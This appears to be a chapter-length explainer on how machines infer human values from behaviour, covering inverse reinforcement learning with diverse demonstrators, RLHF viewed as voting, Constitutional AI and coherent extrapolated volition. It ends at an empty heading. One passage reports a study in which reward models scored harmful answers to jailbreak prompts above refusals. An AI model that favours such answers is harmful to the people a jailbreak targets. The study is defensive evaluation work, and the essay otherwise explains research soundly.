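The predicted share is 79% with w = 1, a third with w = 0, about 6% with w = −1 and just under 1% with w = −2. The real share is zero, so the machine keeps lowering both weights and infers that everyone dislikes speed and scenery. If a slow road past a rubbish tip then opened, scoring 0 for both, the machine would recommend it to everyone.

The mistake also matters if the drivers all have to travel in one minibus. The valley road would give each of them 6 out of 10, while either of the other roads would give half of them 10 and the rest nothing. Adding up their real preferences, as Harsanyi proposed, favours the valley road, but the pooled reward ranks it last. So a machine has to separate people by what they prefer before it combines their preferences.

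### Sorting people while learning what they want

If each driver were labelled by group, the machine could fit one reward to each group. Usually there are no labels, so it has to find the groups and the rewards together. A common method, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at each group's reward. It then estimates how likely each driver is to belong to each group, refits the rewards using those probabilities as weights, and repeats these two steps.

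Suppose the machine starts with a rough guess that one group values each point of speed at 0.1 and the other values each point of scenery at 0.1. A driver from the speed group would then take the motorway 49% of the time, and a driver from the scenery group 18% of the time. If a driver took the motorway on all three of her recorded trips, the odds that she belongs to the speed group are about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. After the machine refits the rewards, that probability rises above 99.9% in the next round.

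This works only because the machine observed her more than once. With one trip per driver, the probability would never rise above its initial 73%, because a crowd of drivers who each have one of two fixed preferences would produce the same data as a crowd of drivers who choose at random each morning.

Sorting also leaves some of her preferences undetermined. If she likes speed at all, her trips are consistent with any weight on scenery below two-thirds of her weight on speed, including a negative one. Knowing her group therefore doesn't tell us whether she would enjoy a view that didn't slow her down.

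### Separating shared rules from personal tastes

Drivers with different tastes still obey the same speed limits and keep off the same private land. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) set out to learn both the tastes and the shared limits from unlabelled records. Their method, MOCI, assumes that each group has its own weights and that some places are off limits to everyone. Within a group, the probabilities of permitted routes follow the Boltzmann formula, and any route through a forbidden place has a probability of 0.

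MOCI sorts the records and fits the weights as above, with one extra step in each round. It lists the places nobody visited and tries forbidding each in turn. Forbidding a place rules out the routes through it, which makes the routes people did take more probable. MOCI keeps the ban that improves the fit most, then looks for another, and stops when the improvement falls below a threshold.

The valley road shows why it helps to sort people before inferring rules. Nobody took it, so it may be closed. A pooled model with both weights at 0 predicts that a third of drivers will take it, and assuming the road is closed raises the log probability of the observed choices by 0.41 per trip. If the machine has found the speed group and given speed a weight of 1, the model predicts that only 1.8% of that group will take the road, and assuming a closure raises the log probability by just 0.018 per trip.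 With a threshold of 0.05, the machine would infer a closure from the pooled model but not from the sorted one.

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids of grass, rock, water and plain tiles. Two simulated travellers, one preferring grass and the other rock, each supplied ten routes, and neither could enter water. MOCI learned from the shuffled routes which terrain each traveller preferred and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked as forbidden some harmless tiles that neither traveller had happened to cross.

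On a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI's average squared error in identifying forbidden tiles was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume a single kind of demonstrator. A further test in the paper's appendix suggests that most of this advantage doesn't come from sorting people. Over 50 runs, MOCI's error was 0.0267 with everyone in one group and 0.0233 with two groups, a small difference next to the variation between runs (a standard deviation of more than 0.03). Sorting did help MOCI explain the demonstrators' routes slightly better.

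The builder has to set the number of groups in MOCI. Too few groups will merge different preferences into one distorted reward, and too many will split a single preference across groups. MOCI also can't represent a rule that people sometimes break, such as a speed limit.

Shah and colleagues hope to apply the method to cancer treatment, where patients have the same safety limits but differ in how much suffering they would accept for a longer life. The problem with the harmless tiles could recur here. If no patient on record chose a certain treatment, perhaps because their hospital didn't offer it, the machine might conclude that the treatment is forbidden.

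### Sorting people by skill

Clustering treats lasting differences between people as differences in taste. It allows for random lapses, but a driver who misreads the sign and misses the motorway exit every day will look as if she prefers the coast.

Perhaps all the drivers want to arrive quickly, and those on the coast road don't know the motorway exists. The trips would be exactly the same as if the drivers had different goals. If so, a machine should learn mainly from the drivers who know about the motorway. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) attribute this approach to Beliaev and colleagues, whose 2022 and 2025 papers estimate each demonstrator's expertise from the data.

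A simple version of such an estimate uses the Boltzmann model and assumes that everyone has the same reward but their own β. Suppose that out of 100 trips Ana takes the motorway 90 times, Ben 60 and Carl 20. The log odds, which again give β times the difference in value, are 2.2 for Ana, 0.4 for Ben and −1.4 for Carl. If β can't be negative, the best fit is that the motorway is better, Ana is over five times as reliable as Ben, and Carl chooses at random, so the machine learns nothing from him.

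That is sensible if Carl is lost, but not if he is the only one who has heard about the roadworks. The method has no separate measure of skill. It finds the reward that makes the crowd as a whole seem most competent, and gives a lower rating to anyone whose actions depart from it. It therefore depends on people sharing a goal and on their mistakes not mostly pointing the same way.

### Learning from imperfect people without a perfect one

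Kim and colleagues don't estimate skill at all. They ask the builder to declare, for each demonstrator, the most she could fall short of the best possible behaviour:

best achievable reward − demonstrator's reward ≤ ε

The machine keeps every reward function that satisfies this for all the demonstrators at once.

Suppose everyone shares one reward function, and the three roads have non-negative values that add up to 1. Before the machine observes anyone, the valley road could be worth as much as 1. The machine then observes a driver with a declared ε of 0.1 who always takes the motorway. The valley road can now be worth at most 0.55, because otherwise she would be giving up more than 0.1. A second driver with the same ε always takes the coast road, which lowers the maximum to 0.40. Each new person either shrinks the set of possible rewards or leaves it unchanged.

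The machine can rule out the true values when its bound assumes people choose better than they do. If the valley road is really worth 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, both drivers fall short by 0.4, and the machine has ruled out those values. An ε of 0.5 would have kept them in the set, but would also have allowed any value for the valley road up to 0.67.

Kim and colleagues proved that a group of poor demonstrators can be enough if their strengths cover the ground between them. They illustrated this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each of 20 simulated demonstrators knew how to use only one portal. To pick one reward from the set, the program looked for the one that best separated the demonstrators from a deliberately bad policy. They then measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the inferred reward, so lower is better:

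| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one different portal | Declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |

Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved in the first case because it rewards whatever is common, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators handled any given portal badly. However, Kim and colleagues gave all the demonstrators the same fixed β in that method, so the comparison doesn't show how an approach that estimates each person's skill, such as Beliaev and colleagues', would have done.

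They found a similar pattern when training a small language model on arithmetic. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one of five tools correctly, such as addition or division. With all five, the learned score was higher for a correct answer than for a nearly correct one about 75% of the time, up from 64% with one demonstrator. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

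Kim and colleagues suggest that a builder who doesn't know the bounds can start with loose ones and tighten them while checking performance. In arithmetic, the builder can check performance against the right answers.

### What a value means and how much it weighs

Unlike speed in the example, values such as safety or fairness don't come with a ready-made score, so two people can disagree about what a value requires as well as how much it matters. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues separate these questions by learning a reward function for each value before learning the weights people give those values.

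In their example, a traveller cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. Higher scores are better.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total (2 × efficiency + sustainability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

She takes the highway, although it is less efficient, because it saves so much fuel. An observer who ranked her values by that one choice would wrongly conclude that she values saving fuel more than efficiency. The weights also depend on the units. If time were measured in a unit half as long, the efficiency scores would double and she would take the city route, unless her weights changed too.

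The program learns what each value means from comparisons of how much better one course of action serves that value than another. It then uses maximum entropy IRL to learn how much weight a person gives each value.

The program recovered the weights of simulated firefighters almost exactly. In a second test on part of Shanghai's road network, it reproduced the simulated drivers' routes perfectly but sometimes inferred the wrong weights. For one driver who gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, it inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also tended to save fuel, so several sets of weights led to the same routes. The mistake would matter if speed and fuel savings no longer went together, for example if the driver bought an electric car. These results are optimistic because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues calculated the weights from the simulated agents' full policies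 instead of from a sample of their trips.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues later combined this with clustering to describe a whole society. Each member says which of two courses of action better serves each value, and which she prefers overall. Their program uses the answers about single values to build one shared definition of each value, and the overall preferences to group people who weigh the values similarly. They designed the program to represent everyone accurately without creating groups that hardly differ.

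In the firefighting test, 15 simulated agents shared five sets of weights, and the program usually found four groups. Its predictions agreed with 97% of the agents' overall preferences. In a driving test, 28 agents shared 14 sets of weights, but the program found only four to six groups, so several minorities were grouped with agents who had different weights. Its predictions agreed with 91% of preferences, and its definition of comfort was wrong in about a quarter of comparisons.

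Both methods assume that people roughly agree on what each value means, which was true in the simulations. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that this assumption may fail in a multicultural society. They note that fairness can mean a balance of give and take, or an equal division of work. Suppose two colleagues both care deeply about fairness, but one wants equal hours and the other thinks the person who asked for the favour should do more. If the machine defines fairness as equal hours, it will infer that the second colleague cares little about fairness.

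### Who is good at values?

Learning mainly from the most skilled people requires a way to identify them. Kim and colleagues could call a demonstrator poor because they knew what the right behaviour was. Drivers who want to arrive quickly can be ranked by travel time. A record of moral conduct contains no comparable measure for choosing whom to learn values from.

The calculation is the same if Ana, Ben and Carl are shopkeepers in the town that shuns a minority, and "turns the customer away" replaces "takes the motorway". It classifies Ana, who turns away 90 customers in 100, as the expert and Carl, who serves four out of five, as someone who chooses at random. Declared bounds would give a better result if the builder declared that Carl falls only slightly short and Ana falls far short. But a builder with the opposite view could declare the opposite, and the data would fit just as well.

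Clustering avoids treating Carl as incompetent. Given enough of each person's record, it can reveal that the town contains more than one set of values, but not which of them a machine should follow. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) favour looking for several points of consensus where people fall into natural clusters, since a single consensus might represent nobody, as with the pooled drivers. Somebody still has to choose how to combine people's values within each cluster. One rule stays as close as possible to the majority, and another protects whoever would be furthest from the result. Liscio and colleagues point out that people may also disagree about which rule to use.

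They also suggest a better response to someone like Carl than marking him down. In their example, a woman called Amber seems to have different values from the rest of her society. Her software assistant asks her why she made a particular choice, because the list of values may omit one that she holds, or the assistant may have misread her behaviour. The process also allows for the possibility that her values really are different. This protects dissenters from careless measurement, but it doesn't establish when a dissenter is right.

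### Moral exemplars

One proposed answer is to learn from moral exemplars, people whom others regard as unusually good. This has an advantage over observing everyone, because people often admire conduct they don't manage themselves. A shopkeeper who turns customers away for fear of her neighbours might name Carl as the best person in town, at least in a secret ballot. Her choice would then reveal something that her behaviour hides.

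The exemplars could also have moral faults. One might be scrupulously honest but stingy, and another generous but unreliable. The portal experiment suggests that a machine could learn from such people together, provided that somebody could say how far each of them falls short. That would take a moral judgement, whereas the shortfall in the portal experiment could be measured.

Whoever chooses the exemplars largely decides what the machine will learn. If the builder chooses them, the machine learns the builder's values indirectly, from the people the builder picked. If the town votes and most residents sincerely despise the minority, they may elect Ana. Choosing by a measurable standard instead, such as the amount a person gives to charity, introduces another proxy reward, and this one favours the rich. If each community picks its own exemplars, the machine again has several standards and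 no way to choose between them.

Even exemplars whom everyone accepts will disagree. A pacifist and a soldier who risked his life to protect civilians may both deserve admiration, but a machine that averaged their conduct would follow neither. An admirable life is also not always a good model for a machine. Many people admire a woman who gives away most of her income, but few would want an assistant to give away most of theirs.

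Exemplars look more useful for narrow tasks with some independent check on the results. A machine that helps to settle disputes could learn from mediators whose settlements both sides still accept a year later. Treating lasting acceptance as the mark of a good settlement is a value judgement, since a weaker party may accept a bad deal because she has no alternative. But both sides of a dispute can understand and argue about that standard, which is much harder with a general claim that somebody is good.

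## Observing paid raters to train language models

Language models learn much of their behaviour from paid raters who compare answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads a prompt and two answers from a model, and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers to predict which ones raters would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

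This is inference from behaviour, as in IRL. The behaviour is a click on one of two answers, and the machine has to infer what made the rater click there. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater picks A over B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model for two options, with β set to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts raters will pick A about 73% of the time. As with the apple and the cake, only the gap between the two scores matters. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

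Raters see only a tiny sample of what a model might write. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the reward model must generalize from raters' choices to new prompts and to answers that nobody compared. It must also generalize to people who gave no ratings.

### Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a machine can interpret clicking, driving a car and pushing a robot's arm in the same way. It needs a list of what the person could have done instead, and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. It then applies the Boltzmann formula to the rewards of those behaviours.

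| What the person does | What else she could have done | What the machine evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two paths | Picked the other | The two paths |
| Demonstrates a path | Demonstrated any other path | All possible paths |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it differently | The robot's path, smoothly bent to fit each push |
| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Stopping now, compared with carrying on |
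| Writes a proxy reward | Written a different one | The behaviour each proxy produces |

The last row is inverse reward design, so IRD and RLHF are two cases of one method.

The options a person chooses between determine how much the machine can learn from her choice. In Jeon and colleagues' example, a robot has to reach a goal without crossing a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, her choice shows how she feels about the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstration shows how she feels about both, because she could also have walked somewhere other than the goal. But the machine has to guess which alternatives a demonstrator considered, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong reward. A rater's two options are known because they are on the screen, although she may dislike both.

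### Who the raters are and how they judge

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list places where developers and researchers had found raters, including the online marketplaces Mechanical Turk and Upwork, the contractors Scale AI and Lionbridge, and platforms that researchers built themselves. Conitzer and colleagues think the choice of raters deserves much more discussion than it has had. They suggest borrowing the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting the people a system affects elect representatives.

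Raters usually judge by criteria that the developer supplies, such as "helpful" or "unbiased". For one dataset, Anthropic told raters to prefer helpful and honest answers in some comparisons, and answers that didn't go along with harmful requests in the others. A rater's choice therefore reflects both her own preferences and the company's instructions. If the instructions lead her to reject as harmful an answer that she would have found useful, the machine learns something about what the company wants. As with the roboticists in the warehouse of mock homes, the machine learns the designer's wishes through somebody else's interpretation of them.

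In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people for their own opinions of language models' answers instead of giving them rating guidelines. They recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through the online research site Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. In each conversation, a participant wrote an opening message, saw up to four answers from different models, and rated each from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked for some conversations about the participant's values and some about controversial subjects, because they expected people to disagree most on these topics.

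The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only participants in the US were counted. Among the small models, Mistral 7B rose seven places with participants from Africa, and LLaMA 7B fell seven with those from Asia. The rankings also varied by chance, as the top ten models often changed places when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people at random.

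They then let a small group choose one model for everybody, and measured how much other people liked the choice. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model with poor average ratings. In the US sample, 100 men chose worse for the population than 100 representative people did. A group of 100 white participants chose at least as well for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white, a difference that the population's average rating doesn't show.

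The most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of giving the answer a participant liked best. Picking at random from four answers would give 25%, but most people still preferred another answer. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't expect one model to satisfy everyone.

The models date from 2023 and were instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer, so the rankings no longer matter much. The participants were English-speaking online workers, disproportionately white, Western and educated. A more diverse sample would probably show more disagreement.

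### How pooled choices become a vote

A reward model trained on many raters has to turn their disagreements into one score for each answer. Suppose three raters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. The Borda count, a voting rule that takes its name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an answer 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place:

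- A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points
- B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points
- C gets 2 × 1 = 2 points

B wins, although three of the five raters prefer A to B.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same order. If the raters compare every pair and the model can give each answer any score, the best fit is about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These scores predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A.

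This happens because training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than predicted, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. The scores settle only when each answer's average predicted win rate matches the real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must follow the order of the real win rates, which is also the Borda order. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% on average (40% against A and 100% against C), and C wins 20%, so B scores highest, followed by A and then C.

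Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this holds in general when the model has unlimited data and can give each answer any score. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the example, the hidden context is who the rater is, but it can also be her mood, her mistakes or the instructions she received. According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematical identity behind the result goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

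Borda is a reasonable rule for some purposes. It favours answers that most people can accept over answers that some love and others hate, though critics say this rewards blandness.

It also has the weakness that adding a similar answer can change the winner. Without C, A would win by three votes to two. Every rater puts C directly below B, so C might be a slightly worse paraphrase of B, and adding it gives B an extra win from every rater. Voting theorists call such options clones. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so an answer's score can depend on how many versions are in the sample.

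Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives an answer less weight if it has many close neighbours. Somebody must decide how to measure closeness, and the guarantee assumes that raters are almost evenly split between nearly identical answers. In the example, B would still win with half the weight on A and a quarter each on B and C, because all five raters prefer B to C.

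Further training can magnify a small error in the scores. In the usual method, which penalises the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(t × score)

where t says how strongly the developer pushes towards high scores. If the original model gave A and B equally often, B becomes about 1.4 times as common as A with t = 1, and about 21 times as common with t = 10.

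### What a comparison leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. If 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10, then mentioning it to everyone is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user on average. But 80% of the comparisons favour answers that omit the grant, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

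More comparisons wouldn't help, because the clicks would be exactly the same if the poorer students gained only 1, even though the average would then be −0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. Clicks don't record how much people care, so adding up utilities, as Russell proposes, requires other information. The order learned from comparisons matches the order of average utilities when the hidden differences affect every answer in the same random way, as ordinary noise might, but the two can differ when one answer matters far more to some people than to others.

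Asking each person more than one question can help distinguish indifference from disagreement. If everyone makes a single comparison, a population that doesn't care either way produces the same 50–50 split as one divided into two groups with opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can separate the groups, under fairly mild assumptions. A machine needed several trips from each driver for the same reason, to tell lasting tastes from random choices.

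The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If two of the three raters who like A falsely put B last, B drops from 7 points to 5 and A wins with 6. Conitzer and colleagues describe a similar problem with number ratings. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, while two others give it 6. She can bring the average down from 5 to 4, closer to what she wants, by reporting 0. If the developer uses the median instead, it stays at 6 whatever she reports. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly she feels, so it would not help the poorer students either.

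Paid raters may not care enough to manipulate anything. Their incentives come from the job, and Kirk and colleagues warn that these incentives may not match the wider public's interests.

### Modelling the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. An answer that divides people might have the same average score as one that everyone finds mediocre, but the divisive answer has a wider range.

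They tested this on the Anthropic dataset that combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. They removed the labels that distinguished the two kinds, then gave each reward model pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

| Reward model | Comparisons used | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
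|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the bottom 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling the two kinds of comparison made the single-score model rate the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, because harmful answers often looked more helpful than refusals. Judging each answer by the low end of its range, much as the IRD robot plans for the worst case, reduced these errors, while modelling the range didn't reduce them by itself.

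In one version of the method, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that raters are applying different standards.

The jailbreaks are old, and the experiment measured which answers the reward models preferred, not what a chatbot trained with them would say. Pessimism also involves choosing whose objections count. It works well when the objection is that an answer helps someone build a weapon, but it could also suppress an answer that a minority needs and others find offensive.

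### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

If RLHF is already a vote, developers could choose the voting rule deliberately. Conitzer and colleagues propose having several people rank the answers to each prompt, then combining their rankings with an explicit voting rule before training the reward model. In another version of their proposal, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, then simulates a representative population and combines the predicted ratings. That would correct for a skewed set of raters, but the Penn State study of AI personas found that simulated people can be stereotypes.

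Adding a voting rule may not be enough, because a reward model's scores all depend on the same internal weights, so it can't score each answer independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that score an answer by adding up its weighted features. They proved that Bradley–Terry training can make such a model rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

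A small example shows how. Suppose the reward model describes answers by length and politeness.

| Answer | Length | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Long and slightly politer | 2 | 1.01 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |

In one example, 60% of raters want long answers and 40% want short ones. Everyone also likes politeness a little, so all of them prefer the politer of the two long answers. The raters compare every pair of answers, and the reward model that best fits their choices has weights of about 0.29 for length and −0.07 for politeness. It therefore scores the ruder long answer above the politer one, contrary to every rater's preference.

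The model goes wrong because it is fitted to the raters' disagreement about length. Raters split 60–40 on long against medium and also on long against short, so the two gaps in score should be equal. But the difference in length is twice as big in the second comparison. The short answer happens to be the least polite, so a negative weight on politeness narrows the gap in score between it and the long one. This improves the fit on several disputed comparisons but worsens it on the one where all the raters agree.

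Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids this. It gives each answer a Copeland score, which is the number of other answers it beats by a majority. The rule gives first place to the highest-scoring answer that the reward model can rank first, then fills each later place in the same way. It never puts an answer above one that every rater prefers to it. With the five raters from earlier, A beats both other answers and B beats one, so the order is A, B, C if the model can represent it.

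Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. Their rule also requires the majority's view on every pair, which developers would have to estimate from a few comparisons per person. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes a more practical approach, with an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preference less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model on both real and synthetic data. How to run it efficiently with many answers is still an open question.

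Some developers already change the rule, perhaps without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This treats a 51–49 split as unanimous and, when applied to every pair, turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule.

The choice of rule can decide everything. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three answers:

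| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities conflict. C wins by the Borda count. A wins if voters eliminate the answer with the fewest first-place votes and then choose between the other two. B wins under ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority when the majorities conflict.

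The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions unless one person dictates the result. The usual condition to give up is that the combined order of options A and B must not depend on what people think of option C. A developer can therefore use social choice theory to learn which conditions each rule fails, but still has to decide which failure to accept.

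Another option is Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average, instead of a single winner. For the 23 voters, the mixture is A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. This method has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility when each rater makes one comparison. If raters are Boltzmann-rational with a large β and their utilities run from 0 to 1, the best policy's average utility is at most about β/2 times this method's. With Bradley–Terry training, the factor can be about β or more. The guarantee is still weak, since a β of 20 allows a tenfold loss. Because the model draws its answers from a mixture, two people who ask the same question may get opposing answers by chance.

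### Separate reward models

When raters disagree, a developer can fit a separate reward model to each cluster of raters, as with the drivers who wanted speed or scenery, or to each user. Few people supply enough choices to train a whole network, so Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a small set of reward components from everybody and then estimate how much weight each user gives each one. Estimating the weights may take only a handful of choices per user.

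PRISM supports doing this. Kirk and colleagues found small groups of nearly identical prompts from very different people, who rated the answers differently. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists, and one set of scores was unlikely to suit them all.

Personal models give each person the answers they like, so nobody is outvoted, but this has drawbacks as well as benefits on questions about religion or politics. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they note calls to limit it. Kirk and colleagues add that some preferences harm the person who has them or other people.

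Separate models also don't help when people have to share a decision. Conitzer and colleagues compare the situation to friends choosing a restaurant, who can split up if they disagree, but a government that wants one system for all its citizens can't give each group its own. And if different groups build systems with different goals, those systems may conflict.

### Written principles and AI raters

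Constitutional AI replaces many of the human comparisons with a language model's. The developer first has a model revise its own answers to fit a written set of principles. The developer also shows a second model some of these principles and two answers, and asks which answer is better. The probabilities the second model gives to the two answers become the training data for the reward model. Developers can fit the same Bradley–Terry model to these choices as to human ones.

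The people whose behaviour counts are then mainly those who wrote the charter. Conitzer and colleagues quote the method's inventors as saying they chose their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI instead drew on public input, but someone must still choose whom to ask, combine their suggestions and decide what happens when two principles conflict. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the same aggregation problem at the level of principles.

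PRISM offers some evidence about what a public charter might contain. Before their conversations, participants wrote instructions for an ideal AI system, and factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness were common themes. Most also agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers mattered, rating their importance at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They agreed much less about how important it was for a system to reflect their own values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. A public vote would probably settle only the principles that most people already agree on, so whoever drafts the charter would have to decide the contested ones.

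Participants' stated priorities in the survey were also only weakly related to how they judged real answers. Kirk and colleagues think the task design or the particular conversations may partly explain this. If the gap is real, a model that follows people's stated principles will behave differently from one that learns from their choices, and neither the principles nor the choices show which model people would want after thinking about it.

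It is hard to say how much of the rating people still do. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues called RLHF the primary strategy at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google for making models more capable and controllable. Halpern and colleagues treated it as the leading example of learning from human feedback in June 2026, but their survey doesn't measure how developers divide rating between people and AI. That division affects how much anyone outside a company can influence its models. A better sample of raters, like the one PRISM aimed for, changes a model only to the extent that the developer trains on their choices. Where AI raters make the comparisons, a wider public can influence the model only through the charter or the data used to train those raters.

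## Correcting what is observed by asking what people would endorse

Raters' clicks and public charters both record what people want now. Some researchers want machines to aim instead for reflective endorsement, the approval people would still give if they were well informed and had thought carefully. These researchers all treat what people do as evidence of what they value, but don't think it settles what a machine should do.

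Suppose a machine has a perfect model of what residents want in the town where shopkeepers turn away an ethnic minority, and 90% of them sincerely want the practice to continue. It doesn't follow that the machine should help. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as "a machine should do what most people want", and more observation can't supply it. If the machine found that the residents believe in majority rule, it would still need a reason to act on their belief.

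People's choices can also be a poor guide to their own interests. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people's preferences adapt to the options they have. If a woman from the minority stops going into town because the shops always turn her away, a machine that watches her may infer that she doesn't care for shopping.

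### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal of the same name (CEV) for a machine much more intelligent than people. In Yudkowsky's first example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

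CEV applies this idea to everything people might want from such a machine. The machine would work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. To illustrate the third condition, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but really he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. The machine examines Fred's mind, predicts that with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, and leaves the killing out of his volition. The fourth condition is included because people develop their values by living and arguing with each other.

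The machine also estimates how far to trust each prediction. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable a person's future wishes are, and "muddle" for how much they contradict each other. Someone who would refuse a banana if he had one, and complain if he didn't, is muddled. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is today. Fred would agree about the diamond at once, but might need years of education to accept some other conclusions.

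Yudkowsky would count the wishes of everyone now alive, because he thought programmers had no right to a larger say than anyone else. He tested this view by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers were building the machine. He would advise them to ask what they and the rest of the world would think if they knew more, rather than program in their own morality. He followed this advice himself because he expected that they would give it to him.

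The machine acts on people's extrapolated wishes where they agree and leaves the options open where they diverge. In measuring agreement, it might give a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people more weight than a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Warnings also count for more than requests. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. The machine might then stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it wouldn't fill their lives with them. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should fail visibly and safely.

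Yudkowsky revised the proposal within two days. He decided that the machine should first find out what process people would want for making such decisions, and could then adopt that process in place of CEV. The rules about weighing agreement became a guess at what the process might include. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* records that he considered the essay obsolete almost immediately, but philosophers and AI researchers still use it as a point of comparison.

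### Would people agree?

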